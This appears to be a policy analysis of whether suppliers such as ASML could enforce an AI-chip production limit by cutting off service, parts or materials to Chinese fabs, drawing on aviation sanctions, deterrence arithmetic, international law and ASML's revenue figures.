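Chinese chipmakers have been stockpiling equipment and spare parts, but nobody outside knows how much. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition machines, told investors that Chinese customers would probably buy less soon. CSIS explains that these customers had struggled to absorb the equipment and spare parts they had bought early, and that many machines were probably still waiting to be installed. A month later, a Lam Research executive described similar stockpiling. Even the total value of the stockpiled parts wouldn't show how long a fab could keep running, because the fab might still lack one part it needed.

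A fab that runs low on spare parts can try the second-hand market. Some of the parts in the Chinese upgrades came from scanners taken apart abroad, and Reuters found that auctions in China were selling older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025. International banks regularly auction used chipmaking machines, and buyers sometimes go through chains of intermediary companies to hide who the parts are for. Enforcing an agreement would require policing these sales as well as ASML's own, which is difficult for ordinary parts that fit thousands of legal machines.

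The remaining option is to make parts locally. A DUV scanner has tens of thousands of parts in about a dozen main groups, and China lags in two of them, lenses and light sources, according to TNW's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. ASML's subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton dominate the light sources. Beijing RSLaser has supplied light sources for older machines. One person quoted in the article said that building a light source is easy but making it run very stably at high power is difficult.

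A fab may not need a new lens during a cut-off, but laser chambers wear out sooner. If only ASML withdrew, the fab might turn to Gigaphoton for replacements. If Japan joined the cut-off, the fab would depend on RSLaser or used chambers.

In December 2024 the United States restricted software that could unlock ASML's DUV scanners for multi-patterning. The American Enterprise Institute writes that Chinese engineers have reportedly kept developing their own tools for making seven-nanometre chips on these machines. This is a reason to expect a fab to get around a software throttle eventually.

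### Would a service ban teach the target?

Some opponents of a service ban think it would fail and also help China build its own scanners. The fullest version of this argument is in "Lithography War: Never Interrupt the Enemy…", an article apparently by Lithos Graphien. According to Hardwareluxx's summary, the article argues that China's roughly 343 ASML immersion scanners would keep running after ASML left. Local companies would take over the maintenance and hire ASML's specialists. They would also get detailed data from machines in daily production, which they could use to analyse faults and improve their own designs.

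The mechanism is plausible. A new scanner maker's hardest problem is that it has few machines in use, so it rarely sees how a part behaves after a year of printing wafers. Three hundred working ASML scanners would provide some of that experience. Local firms would learn which parts fail, have a reason to make replacements, and find out within months whether they last. Chinese fabs would also have to buy from these firms, whereas today a fab that can get an ASML part has little reason to risk a local one.

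ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, similarly told the Dutch newspaper NRC in a December 2024 interview that he wanted ASML to keep servicing its machines in China so that Chinese companies wouldn't maintain them alone and possibly leak sensitive information, according to TrendForce. In May 2026 he also warned that tighter curbs would push China towards creating competing tools, according to Global Times' *ASML CEO says tighter curbs to push China toward creating competing tools* (2026). Global Times is Chinese state media, and ASML earns money from the service it wants to continue, so neither is neutral on this. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) relays a cruder version of the argument from critics of the act, who say that without maintenance, Chinese chipmakers could take apart, modify and copy the scanners they have.

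There are good reasons to doubt that a ban would speed up reverse engineering much. Reuters found that about 100 recent graduates in China were already disassembling and reassembling components from DUV and EUV machines. A camera films each desk, and anyone who reassembles a component gets a bonus. ASML was still servicing scanners in Chinese fabs at the time, so continued servicing does not prevent reverse engineering. A ban would add data from running machines and a bigger market for local parts.

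CSIS also found no simple link between export controls and Chinese progress. In 2015, years before the main controls, China published a plan to make immersion scanners before 2025 and EUV scanners before 2030. Research spending by its listed toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. By 2023, Chinese toolmakers still supplied only about 10 to 15 per cent of the equipment bought in China, nearly all of it for older chips. China did much better in solar cells and electric cars, which faced no such controls. Foreign companies helped to train local suppliers in those industries, and foreign toolmakers that stay in China may teach their customers too.

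CSIS's best example of learning under pressure is YMTC, the flash-memory maker. In 2019 it began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain, and more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on it full time. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at that point, but it feared they would and was preparing for them.

If fear of a service cut-off is enough to make a fab prepare, an agreement that threatened one as a penalty would have the drawback of pushing fabs to learn to maintain their own machines, even if nobody ever broke a limit. A fab might then learn little from a short cut-off that it hadn't already tried to learn.

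### Repairing and copying

Responding to the claim that an EUV scanner had reached China, Gilli and his co-authors argue that access to a machine transfers much less knowledge than people fear. In their view, a buyer could learn about individual components and some of the design choices. The hard part is making all the components work together when each one produces heat, vibration and contamination that can disturb the others. ASML and its suppliers learned to do this through decades of tests and failures. Much of that knowledge is tacit, a skill that people have but never wrote down. It is also spread across many companies in different countries, so hiring a few dozen engineers wouldn't be enough to acquire it.

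This is a strong reply to the fear that China will copy EUV scanners soon, but it applies less well to repair. A company that copies a scanner has to make the parts and get them to work together. A fab under a cut-off already owns a scanner that ASML has built and made work. When it breaks, the fab has to find the fault, replace the part and bring the machine back within tolerance.

Gilli and colleagues also doubt that maintenance skill transfers with the hardware, because ASML's engineers train for a long time and diagnose much by feel. But they are considering a country that obtains a machine without the people who know it. A fab that has run twenty EUV scanners for several years has records of past faults and technicians who have watched ASML's engineers at work, and it may have hired some of those engineers. Its staff would still be worse at maintenance than ASML's, who can call on colleagues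 who have seen the same fault in other fabs, but they would know far more than someone who had smuggled in a machine.

Their reply regains much of its force once the original parts run out. The fab then has to get someone to make a collector mirror or a droplet generator, so repair becomes a form of copying. This is easier than copying a whole scanner, because the new part only has to fit into a machine that already works, and Gilli and colleagues accept that access to hardware may speed up learning about components. But a mirror that reflects slightly less light, or a generator whose droplets drift, would slow the scanner or make it print badly.

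The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Gilli and colleagues say that China lacks accumulated operating experience and can't get it by taking a machine apart. The learning argument is that a service ban would make China accumulate that experience. If both are right, a long cut-off would make Chinese firms noticeably better at maintaining DUV scanners and somewhat better at building them. It would help much less with EUV, since no Chinese fab is known to run an EUV scanner.

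### Scanners made in China

If a fab can't repair its scanners, it might replace them. China began producing its own immersion scanners in 2026. The maker is Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, according to Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*. Aishengna is a state-owned company founded in 2023 that has absorbed teams from several Chinese lithography firms. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. Potkin's article of 28 July described the deliveries as still to come, but two days later DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five.

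Either way, these are early machines. Potkin's source expected them to need more testing and considered them far behind ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase cautioned that making a handful of scanners is different from making scanners that can print thousands of wafers accurately and reliably.

Forecasts differ considerably on how long that will take. Analysts at the bank UBS used patents on light sources and lasers to judge that China is about where ASML was in 2004, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more pessimistic about China's DUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*.

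| Who expects it | What China would achieve | When |
|---|---|---|
| UBS | Volume production of immersion DUV scanners | In two to five years, so about 2028 to 2031 |
| AI Futures Project | Immersion DUV scanners on a commercial scale | Mid-2030s |
| Chinese government (its goal) | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the EUV project | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2030 |
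| UBS | A viable alternative to ASML's EUV scanners | Not within a decade |

UBS and the AI Futures Project may be measuring different things, since a state-backed company could build many scanners several years before they were good enough to compete with ASML's.

Even the Chinese plan would supply few scanners for the country as a whole. The 25 due by the end of 2027 would equal about 7 per cent of the 343 ASML machines. TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) cites a figure of 95 DUV systems imported in 2025 alone, and ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners worldwide that year, according to a Reuters article carried by Euronext.

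The fab in the model has only 20 scanners, so a government that gave it priority could send it 20 Aishengna machines in one year. That wouldn't restore its output of AI chips, because Aishengna's machines are meant for 28-nanometre chips. They might be able to print some of the less demanding layers, which would free the remaining ASML scanners for the critical ones. But the fab would first have to test the new machines, which could take many months, and make their patterns line up with those of the old ones. Even Nikon's immersion scanners, which compete with ASML's when used alone, are hard to match to them on a production line designed around ASML, according to Hardwareluxx.

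Foreign suppliers would also keep some leverage over the new scanners. Most of the components are Chinese, but Tom's Hardware reports that some critical parts come from Japan and that delays at local suppliers held back production in 2026. If Japan withheld those parts, the new scanners might run into trouble along with the machines they were replacing.

There is no such replacement for EUV. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. It filled almost a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but it hadn't made a working chip. The team used parts salvaged from older ASML machines and export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. The main obstacle was the optics, since the team couldn't get mirrors like those from Zeiss.

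The prototype's working light source is its most relevant feature for a cut-off fab, because the source is the part of an EUV scanner that wears fastest. If former ASML engineers can build one, they can probably learn to refurbish some of its parts. But the project took about six years and thousands of engineers across many organisations, and a source that works in tests may still be far from reliable enough to run all week in a fab.

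### Russia's airliners

No advanced fab has kept its machines running after their makers withdrew. Airlines in Russia and Iran have had to do this with large fleets of aircraft, and neither country's fleet collapsed.

Airbus and Boeing stopped sending parts and technical support to Russia in early March 2022, days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Their aircraft carried most of Russia's passengers. Western governments banned the sale of aircraft and parts. Foreign leasing companies demanded the return of more than 400 jets, but Russia kept most of them.

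Almost three years after losing the makers' support, Russian airlines were carrying as many passengers as before, although many people had expected large parts of the fleet to be grounded within a year or so. They carried about 111 million passengers in 2021, 95 million in 2022, 105 million in 2023 and nearly 112 million in 2024. Part of the fall in 2022 happened because much foreign airspace closed to Russian planes and several airports in southern Russia shut, not because of maintenance.

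They did this with the same methods a fab would use. By August 2022 they were stripping some aircraft for parts, including a nearly new Airbus A350. The government had advised this, hoping the rest could fly until at least 2025. Russian firms took over maintenance that the makers or foreign workshops used to do, and in 2023 Aeroflot sent an Airbus A330 to Iran for repair. Above all, the airlines kept getting parts. Journalists who examined customs records found that at least $1.2 billion of aircraft parts reached Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023, many through intermediaries in countries that hadn't joined the sanctions.

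From the start of 2022 to the end of 2023, the Russian state put about $12 billion in subsidies and loans into civil aviation, including money for its own aircraft makers. Technical incidents reportedly became more frequent, although counts vary by source.

The newest aircraft did worst. In late 2024, the Russian press reported that 34 of the country's 66 Airbus A320neo-family jets were out of service. Many of them have a recent type of Pratt & Whitney engine that needs frequent inspection and specialised repair, which Russian workshops couldn't do. Older Airbus and Boeing models, with engines that many companies around the world know how to overhaul, kept flying. EUV scanners are more like the newer jets, and immersion DUV scanners are more like the older ones.

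### Iran's aircraft

Iran has been under American restrictions for most of the time since its 1979 revolution. Its airline industry has survived, but it has shrunk and its aircraft have aged. In late 2021 an official of Iran's airline association said that more than half of the country's passenger aircraft, over 170, were grounded, mostly for lack of parts such as engines. After the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran ordered around 200 new aircraft from Western makers, but only 16 arrived before the United States left the deal and cancelled the licences.

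Iranian airlines filled some of the gap with used planes bought through front companies. In 2022, for example, four Airbus A340s supposedly bound for Uzbekistan landed in Iran and stayed there.

Iran's air force is a more extreme case. It received 79 American F-14 fighters in the 1970s and lost official support for them in 1979. It stripped some of the jets for parts, made certain parts itself and smuggled in others. Forty years later, at most a few dozen of the jets were still usable. From 2007, the United States shredded its own retired F-14s to keep their parts from reaching Iran.

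Experience in the two countries suggests that a fleet can survive for a very long time while the number of working machines falls. But for a penalty meant to prevent a stockpile of AI chips, a fab's output in the first year or two matters more than its survival over decades. That makes Russia the better comparison, and it is discouraging because Russian airlines lost little capacity in that time. However, they kept receiving parts. An agreement that most supplier countries had joined should let fewer parts through than sanctions that China, Turkey and the Gulf states didn't join.

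### Old ASML machines in Russia

A reader of Lithos Graphien's 2024 article pointed to a Dutch news report that Russia was still using old ASML scanners to make chips for weapons. The reader added that the spare parts apparently came mostly through China.

ASML introduced this generation of machines in the 1990s, long before immersion lithography. They print features many times larger than those on an AI chip, so they can tolerate errors that would ruin an advanced wafer. There are also plenty of used ones to strip for parts. The case shows the risk of smuggling through third countries, but it is little evidence of how a seven-nanometre line would cope with a cutoff, let alone an EUV one.

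### Why EUV would be harder

The airlines' most useful resource was the large supply of aircraft owned by others. Tens of thousands of airliners are in service, thousands more are in storage or scrapped, and dozens of countries have independent workshops and parts dealers. By contrast, ASML has made about 340 EUV scanners. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reports ASML's claim that it knows where every one is, including the 26 no longer in use. ASML also claims that only it can transport them, that it monitors them online, and that its own engineers handle the components it ships to fabs.

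If this is accurate, there is hardly any second-hand market to buy from. A few components may still leak out through ASML's suppliers, and some industry experts suspect this has happened. But a fab would need a steady supply. Even if droplet generators now last three times as long as in 2019, smugglers would have to deliver one every four or five days to keep 20 scanners running.

Airlines also have more time to find parts. A well-proven jet engine can often fly more than 10,000 hours before it needs an overhaul, while a droplet generator lasted about 700 hours in 2019. An airline can spend months looking for an engine part while the rest of the fleet keeps flying, but a shortage of droplet generators would soon stop every EUV scanner in a fab.

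A scanner's performance also fails differently from an aircraft's. An old aircraft with a worn cabin and higher fuel consumption still gets its passengers to their destination, but a scanner that has drifted by two nanometres may process as many wafers as before and produce almost no good chips.

A fab can experiment with untested parts more freely than an airline can. A part that fails in flight may kill people, so even a desperate airline has to be careful, while a fab whose scanner part fails loses some wafers and perhaps an expensive mirror. The fab can try locally made parts on one machine and adjust them based on the results. This could help a lot with DUV scanners, because China has hundreds of similar machines and a supply of used parts. An EUV fab could experiment too, but it would probably have only a few weeks' worth of some parts to experiment with.

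## Can the penalty be matched to the size of the overrun?

Suppliers can match only the milder measures to the size of an overrun with any accuracy. A full service cut-off does the fab little harm until its stocks run low, and then the damage keeps growing until it is many times larger than the overrun.

Suppose an agreement allows a fab to make 10,000 wafers of AI chips a month, and the fab makes 10,500 a month for a year. At fifty chips a wafer, that is 300,000 extra chips, or about 5 per cent of a year's output. A matching penalty would reduce the fab's output by roughly the same amount.

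### Measures from mild to severe

Nobody has tried most of these measures on a running advanced fab, so the table gives rough judgements.

| Measure | Output it costs | How soon it acts | How easily suppliers can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold upgrades | None now, only future gains | When the next upgrade is due | Easily |
| Withhold software updates | Little, unless the fab changes its process | Months or years | Easily |
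| Slow the scanners or worsen their overlay | As much as the supplier chooses, if the fab can't undo it | Once the scanner installs the new software | Easily, with another update |
| Ration parts | In line with the shortfall | Once spares run out | Fairly easily, if the fab hasn't stripped any machines |
| Withdraw engineers | Uncertain, probably more for EUV than DUV | Probably weeks for EUV, months for DUV | Within weeks, if the engineers are still available |
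| Stop materials | Everything, once stocks run out | Weeks to about nine months | Fairly easily, with new deliveries |
| Disable machines | Everything | At once | Unknown |

Withholding upgrades hurts a fab even though its output stays the same. ASML reports that its NXE:3800E scanner prints 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous model. In 2025 ASML carried out many NXE:3800E upgrades on machines already in customers' fabs. But a fab at its production limit can't legally use the extra speed to make more AI chips, so it would lose only the chance to make them more cheaply or to make more of something else.

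Slowing the scanners would be easier to match to the overrun. To bring the fab from 5 per cent above its limit to 5 per cent below it, ASML would have to slow a scanner from 230 wafers an hour to about 208. A year at that speed would offset the overrun. Lithos Graphien points out that a throttled scanner would keep its resale value, because ASML could restore its performance for a buyer elsewhere. Worsening the overlay is a cruder option, because a small loss of accuracy might spoil few chips, while a slightly larger one might make the whole process unusable.

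Rationing has the closest precedent, in the yearly licences for Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese fabs. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. government considers annual permits for Samsung and SK hynix*, officials proposed that the companies apply for a fixed set of equipment and materials and specify the quantities in advance. TrendForce adds that anything outside the quota would need separate approval. Officials could use the same paperwork to limit a fab's supplies to slightly less than it needs.

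In the model of spares and failures, 20 scanners need 40 parts a year. If suppliers delivered only 38, the number of running scanners would eventually fall to 19, a loss of 5 per cent, and stay there, because failures on 19 scanners use up only 38 parts a year. Taking parts from stopped scanners would slow the fall but wouldn't change the final number.

The fab's own stock of spare parts makes it hard to match the penalty to the overrun. A fab with 20 spares could cover a shortfall of two parts a year for ten years. Suppliers would first have to stop deliveries until the spares ran out, which takes six months in the model, and then begin rationing parts. They would need to know how many spares of each kind the fab had.

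Rationing photoresist would be more exact. At the rate in the smuggling example, 10,000 wafers a month need 300 litres and 9,500 need 285. Photoresist also expires, so a hidden stock would distort the calculation for months rather than years.

Disabling the machines is the harshest measure on the list, but it might be the easiest to match to the overrun, because suppliers would choose how long it lasted. A fab that produced nothing for 18 days would lose 5 per cent of a year's output, assuming the machines restarted without problems. Nobody outside ASML knows whether they would. According to the Taipei Times, ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry all declined to comment on ASML's reported ability to shut off EUV scanners remotely.

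Some production steps have to follow one another within hours, so a cutoff may also spoil wafers caught between them. The fab could have 42,000 wafers in production, enough to make seven times as many chips as the overrun.

### The cost of a full cut-off

The next table shows what the fab would lose if its suppliers withdrew everything. It uses the model's main case, in which the spares last six months. The losses are running totals, given as multiples of the 0.05 years of output the fab gained by cheating.

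| Time since the cut-off | Loss without cannibalisation | Loss with cannibalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | 0 |
| 9 months | 1.1 times the overrun | 0.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.7 times | 0.9 times |
| 18 months | 11 times | 3.5 times |
| 24 months | 20 times | 7.4 times |

For the first six months the penalty is too weak, because the fab loses no output and can make another 150,000 extra chips if it keeps cheating at the same rate. Without cannibalisation, the lost output equals the original overrun of 300,000 chips after about nine months. By the end of the second year, the loss reaches about 1.02 years of output, or roughly six million chips, compared with 0.37 years of output if the fab cannibalises.

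Ending the cut-off when the loss equals the overrun would make the penalty too large, because the fab would keep losing output while its scanners were repaired. Without cannibalisation, only about 12 of the 20 scanners would still be running at that point. If engineers took six months to bring the others back at a steady pace, the fab would lose almost another 0.1 years of output, and the total penalty would be nearly three times the overrun. To match the penalty to the overrun, suppliers would have to resume service well before the loss reached that size, while they were still guessing how much the fab would lose in total.

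The suppliers control when the cut-off starts and stops, but the size of the loss depends mostly on what the fab has in stock. Without cannibalisation, a fab with no spares loses more than eleven times the overrun in the first year, while one with 40 spares loses nothing. So an operator who stockpiled spares before cheating gets the lightest penalty, and one who went over the limit through a counting error may get the heaviest.

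An EUV fab could lose even more. If it ran out of droplet generators after a month, it would lose about 18 times the overrun in the first year.

A penalty can reasonably exceed the gain from cheating because inspectors may not catch every overrun. If they catch only one in four, the loss has to be at least four times the gain to make cheating unprofitable. A loss of seven times the overrun is therefore defensible if cheating is hard to detect, but twenty times is hard to justify for a declared fab with inspectors inside, where the chance of detection should be well above one in twenty.

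This comparison treats all output as equally valuable. A government that wanted a stockpile for a prohibited AI system might give up a year of phone processor production for 300,000 AI chips, so a penalty that looks excessive when measured in wafers might still not deter it.

### Who else would lose chips

A production limit covers only AI chips, but a cut-off reduces output of every chip the fab makes. If AI chips take up half of the scanner time, a 5 per cent overrun equals 2.5 per cent of the fab's total output for a year, and two years without service would reduce output by about 40 times that amount.

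Bystanders would also lose first if the operator made fewer phone processors to protect its AI chips. Without cannibalisation, half of the scanners would have stopped after about ten months. By then, the phone companies would have lost almost four times as much output as the fab gained by cheating. Rationing parts or resist has the same flaw, because the operator would still decide which chips to make with its limited supplies.

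Memory chips could be an even bigger problem. RCR Wireless' *US mulls conditional chip approvals for Korean firms* reports that Samsung and SK Hynix make up to 40 per cent of their memory chips in China, mostly general-purpose chips rather than the kind used with AI processors. The United States decided against cutting off those fabs. Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Annual China Chip Supply Permits for Samsung, Hynix* (2025) describes the yearly licence as a compromise to avoid disrupting the global electronics industry. The companies had broken no production limit, and a government might treat a fab that had broken one differently, but the case shows that harm to bystanders can push officials towards a milder measure.

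### A machine, a fab or a company

Suppliers could limit the harm by applying the penalty to a single machine. In a fab with 20 scanners, taking one out of use for a year would cut that year's output by about 5 per cent, almost exactly the size of the overrun. Suppliers would at least know which machine they were dealing with, because Lithos Graphien writes that ASML accounts for every scanner and that no Chinese company can run one in secret.

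Withholding parts from that one machine wouldn't work, though. Most parts fit many scanners, so the fab could repair the penalised machine with parts delivered for its neighbours. It could also strip the machine for spares, which would help the other 19 run longer. Inspectors would have to seal the scanner or have it removed, which would require the operator's cooperation.

Penalising the whole fab avoids the problem of parts being shared between machines. It also fits the agreement, since the limit and the inspections would apply to a fab. But if the owner has similar fabs elsewhere, they could send parts and photoresist to the penalised fab, or take over its phone processor production while it concentrated on AI chips.

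Penalising the company would close those routes and reach the people who decided to cheat, but it would also punish fabs that kept to their limits. If the company had five fabs like the one in the example and suppliers cut off all of them, over two years it would lose about as much output as one fab produces in five years, or 100 times the overrun.

The MATCH Act combines the two approaches. It covers any Chinese fab that makes advanced chips, as well as three named companies, according to ChinaTalk. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "disproportionate" in November 2026, according to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ASML bespreken met Trump op G20 in Miami*. IO+ reports that his government would rather decide on licences case by case. The government has an interest in protecting ASML's business, but case-by-case decisions would also suit an agreement that had to treat a 3 per cent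 overrun differently from a 30 per cent one.

The best target for a first offence is probably the offending fab alone, provided the owner's other fabs face the same penalty if they pass supplies to it. Cutting off the whole company makes more sense if its managers organised the overrun across several sites.

### What recovers when service resumes

Some of the damage would end quickly. A scanner that stopped for lack of one part can run again once an engineer fits the part and recalibrates the machine. The fab could also send its worn parts back to ASML for repair. Production would restart within days of new photoresist arriving if the process hadn't changed.

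Cannibalising scanners protects the fab's output during the cut-off but slows its recovery, because the stripped scanners would take longer to return to service. Without cannibalisation, the fab in the model has about 13 stopped scanners after a year, and each needs one part. With cannibalisation it has only about four, but each needs five parts, the one that failed and four that the fab removed, for a total of about 18. Fitting five parts to one scanner and getting it accurate again may be closer to a new installation than to a repair.

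ChinaTalk goes further and says that once the affected tools in Chinese fabs go down, they won't run again. That is plausible while the cut-off lasts. It seems too pessimistic for a fab whose suppliers come back, except perhaps for machines the fab had stripped of nearly all their parts.

Staff may not return at all. The fab may have hired the suppliers' local engineers. Toolmakers also often use subcontractors, according to ChinaTalk, and these may have found other work. ASML would then have to rehire people or train new ones, and it would have less leverage over the fab. If the fab broke its limit again, its staff would already have kept the machines running through one cut-off, so a second would probably harm it less.

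Only some customers would be slow to return. A phone company that moved its processor to another fab would have paid for new masks and spent months on testing, so it would have little reason to come back soon. But very few fabs can make the most advanced chips, and many customers would have nowhere else to go. They would be short of chips until production recovered, and then they would return.

Trust may take longest to recover. Lithos Graphien notes that Chinese companies bought their scanners assuming ASML would support the machines for life, as it still supports scanners it made thirty years ago. After a cut-off, even fabs that had kept to their limits might hoard parts and look for other suppliers.

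### The law on countermeasures

International law has a general rule limiting how far one state may go in responding to another's breach. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set it out in the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The rule covers countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break a state's obligations to another state but are excused because the other state broke the law first. Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights in question. Article 49 requires a state to choose, as far as possible, a measure that lets it resume its obligations afterwards.

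The United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, a collection of commentary and rulings, quotes the World Trade Organization's appeal body, which treated the proportionality rule as customary law. Customary law applies to states without their signing anything, so the rule could bind them even though the articles aren't a treaty.

The articles bind states, not companies. If ASML itself chose to stop serving a fab, the fab's main remedy would be a claim under its service contract. The rule becomes relevant when the Dutch government orders ASML to stop or refuses it a licence.

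Even then, the proportionality rule may not apply. The Commission's commentary, in the chapter *Countermeasures*, distinguishes countermeasures from unfriendly acts that break no obligation, and gives embargoes as an example of such acts. If the Netherlands never promised to allow the service, it can stop the service without justifying the size of the penalty. If stopping the service would break a trade treaty, the treaty's own procedure may come first, as it does in the World Trade Organization. An agreement on chip production could also set its own penalties, which would take precedence over the general rule.

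Where the rule does apply, a penalty of 20 times the overrun isn't automatically unlawful, because courts consider more than quantities. In one dispute, France refused to let an American airline switch to a different size of aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast, and the United States responded by suspending all Air France flights to Los Angeles. The suspension cost the French side more, but the arbitrators accepted it because they also considered the principle at stake. The International Court of Justice was stricter in 1997. Hungary had wrongly abandoned a joint dam project, and Czechoslovakia had responded by diverting the Danube. The court found the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river and had continuing effects on the environment.

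A court might therefore accept a severe cut-off against a government that was secretly building a stockpile for a prohibited AI system, but it would be much less likely to accept one for a counting error. It could also consider the effect on other states, which would make a cut-off harder to justify if it left them short of phone processors and permitted AI chips.

Under the commentary, states may use countermeasures to induce another state to stop its breach and make reparation, but not to punish it. This is hard to reconcile with the argument for a penalty several times larger than the gain. It also suggests a better way to match the penalty to the offence than trying to calculate the lost output. Suppliers could resume service as soon as the operator returned to its limit and surrendered the 300,000 extra chips. In the model, an operator that did so within six months would lose no output,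 while one that held out would bring the larger loss on itself. But an operator would risk little by exceeding its limit if the only penalty were having to give the chips back.

The cut-off is fairly easy to reverse. A government can restore a licence in a day, and much of the lasting damage comes from the operator's decision to strip its own machines. According to the commentary, a state can't always reverse every effect, but if several lawful measures would work, it should choose one that allows it to resume its obligations. Irreparable damage could count as punishment. This is a reason to slow the scanners or ration supplies before a full cut-off, and a strong reason not to use any remote command that would permanently damage a scanner.

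The law also protects some third parties. The commentary accepts that companies may lose business or go bankrupt as a side effect, so a phone company that ran short of processors would probably have no claim. However, in 2008 the tribunal in Corn Products International v. Mexico held that a countermeasure can't take away rights that a foreign investor holds in its own name. If an investment treaty protected a foreign shareholder in the fab, that shareholder might be able to sue a state that was party to the treaty, even if the cut-off was lawful against the host government.

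## Would suppliers and their governments carry out the threat?

Supplier governments would probably carry out a cut-off against a small fab, as the United States did with Fujian Jinhua. They would hesitate much more to cut off a fab whose chips they need, and most AI chips come from fabs like that. However, the threat can deter an operator even if the cut-off is uncertain.

### How likely the penalty has to be

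An operator who cares only about output will keep to the limit if

*d* × *i* × *L* > *G*

Here *d* is the chance that inspectors detect the overrun, and *i* is the chance that suppliers then impose the cut-off. *L* is the output the fab would lose, and *G* is the output it gains by cheating.

In the model, a fab with 20 scanners loses 7.4 times the overrun over two years without service if it cannibalises some scanners for parts, and 20.5 times if it doesn't. If inspectors have an even chance of catching the overrun, suppliers have to impose the penalty in at least 1 ÷ (0.5 × 7.4) = 27 per cent of detected cases for the expected loss to match the overrun. With the larger loss, about 10 per cent is enough. An operator might therefore keep to the limit even if it thinks it would probably escape the cut-off.

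The required chance rises if the extra chips are worth more than the output the fab would lose. A production limit would make AI chips scarce, and buyers who couldn't get them legally might pay far more than the normal price. Export controls have already created such buyers. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) found that several cloud companies and marketplaces in China still offered Nvidia's restricted H100 chips. More recently, a contractor pleaded guilty to diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to China, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. Nobody knows what the mark-up would be under a production limit, so the table shows results for several values.

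| Value of an extra AI chip, relative to the output the fab would lose | Required chance of imposition, loss of 7.4 times | Required chance of imposition, loss of 20.5 times |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 27% | 10% |
| Twice as much | 54% | 20% |
| Three times as much | 81% | 29% |
| Five times as much | Can't deter | 49% |

In the first year, a fab that strips some of its scanners for parts to keep the others running loses only 0.9 times the overrun. An operator who needs the chips within a year and doesn't care what happens afterwards would therefore cheat even if detection and punishment were certain.

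Confiscating the extra chips whenever inspectors caught the operator would halve its expected gain and lower the required chance from 27 to about 14 per cent.

Deterrence depends on the operator's own estimate of *i*, which may depend on several governments. Suppose a full cut-off needs the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, and the operator gives each a 65 per cent chance of acting, independently of the others. The chance of all three acting is then only 27 per cent. This is probably too pessimistic, because the governments would consult one another and the loss of ASML alone would do much of the damage. But it shows how one government's reluctance can weaken the whole threat.

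### What ASML would lose

ASML makes most of its sales in the countries where a cut-off might apply. Asia accounted for €28.1 billion of its €32.7 billion in sales in 2025, according to ASML's *Tax Report 2025*. The amounts below for its three main markets and largest customers are calculated from the shares in ASML's *Annual Report 2025*.

| Source of sales | Share of ASML's total sales, 2025 | Amount |
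|---|---|---|
| China | 29.1% | €9.5 billion |
| Taiwan | 25.5% | €8.3 billion |
| South Korea | 25.0% | €8.2 billion |
| Largest customer | 23.9% | €7.8 billion |
| Two largest customers together | 38.0% | €12.4 billion |

IO+ reports that China accounts for 33 per cent of ASML's revenue, but TrendForce explains that this is China's share of machine sales. The 29.1 per cent in ASML's annual report is China's share of all sales, including service and upgrades.

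The two percentages give a rough estimate of ASML's service sales in China. China accounted for €9.5 billion of total sales and €8.1 billion of machine sales (33 per cent of €24.5 billion). If ASML counts China the same way in both figures, the difference of about €1.4 billion should be service and upgrades, which is between 4 and 5 per cent of the company's total sales. This roughly agrees with the $1 billion to $1.5 billion that IO+ describes as the usual estimate.

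IO+ gives a much larger estimate, reporting that Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, warned that a full ban on servicing in China could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and operating income by 16 to 17 per cent. The attribution is probably a mistake. AllMind AI's *What is MATCH Act and what it means for ASML?* credits the same figures to Bank of America, as the effect of banning both immersion scanners and services. This is more plausible because 14 per cent of ASML's 2025 sales is €4.6 billion, more than three times its apparent service income from China.

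Stopping service at a single fab would cost ASML very little. If the whole €1.4 billion came from China's roughly 343 immersion scanners, a fab with 20 of them would bring in about €80 million a year, or 0.25% of ASML's sales. In April 2024, ASML's outgoing chief executive, Peter Wennink, said a proposed ban on servicing some high-end machines would affect only a few Chinese fabs and wouldn't significantly change the company's outlook for 2025 to 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*.

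The greater danger for ASML is that the fab's owner, or other chipmakers in the same country, would stop buying new machines. Patel and his co-authors argue that toolmakers exaggerate such losses. Their best example is Lam Research, which lost perhaps its largest customer, a Chinese flash-memory maker, in 2023 because of export controls but recovered within a year. They argue that customers outside China make up for such a loss within a few quarters.

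That may be too optimistic for a wider cut-off. Patel and colleagues themselves say that toolmakers' profit margins rose under the controls mainly because Chinese fabs were buying so many of the machines that the rules still allowed. Lam lost one Chinese customer while others were buying more. The toolmakers have not yet had to replace the whole Chinese market.

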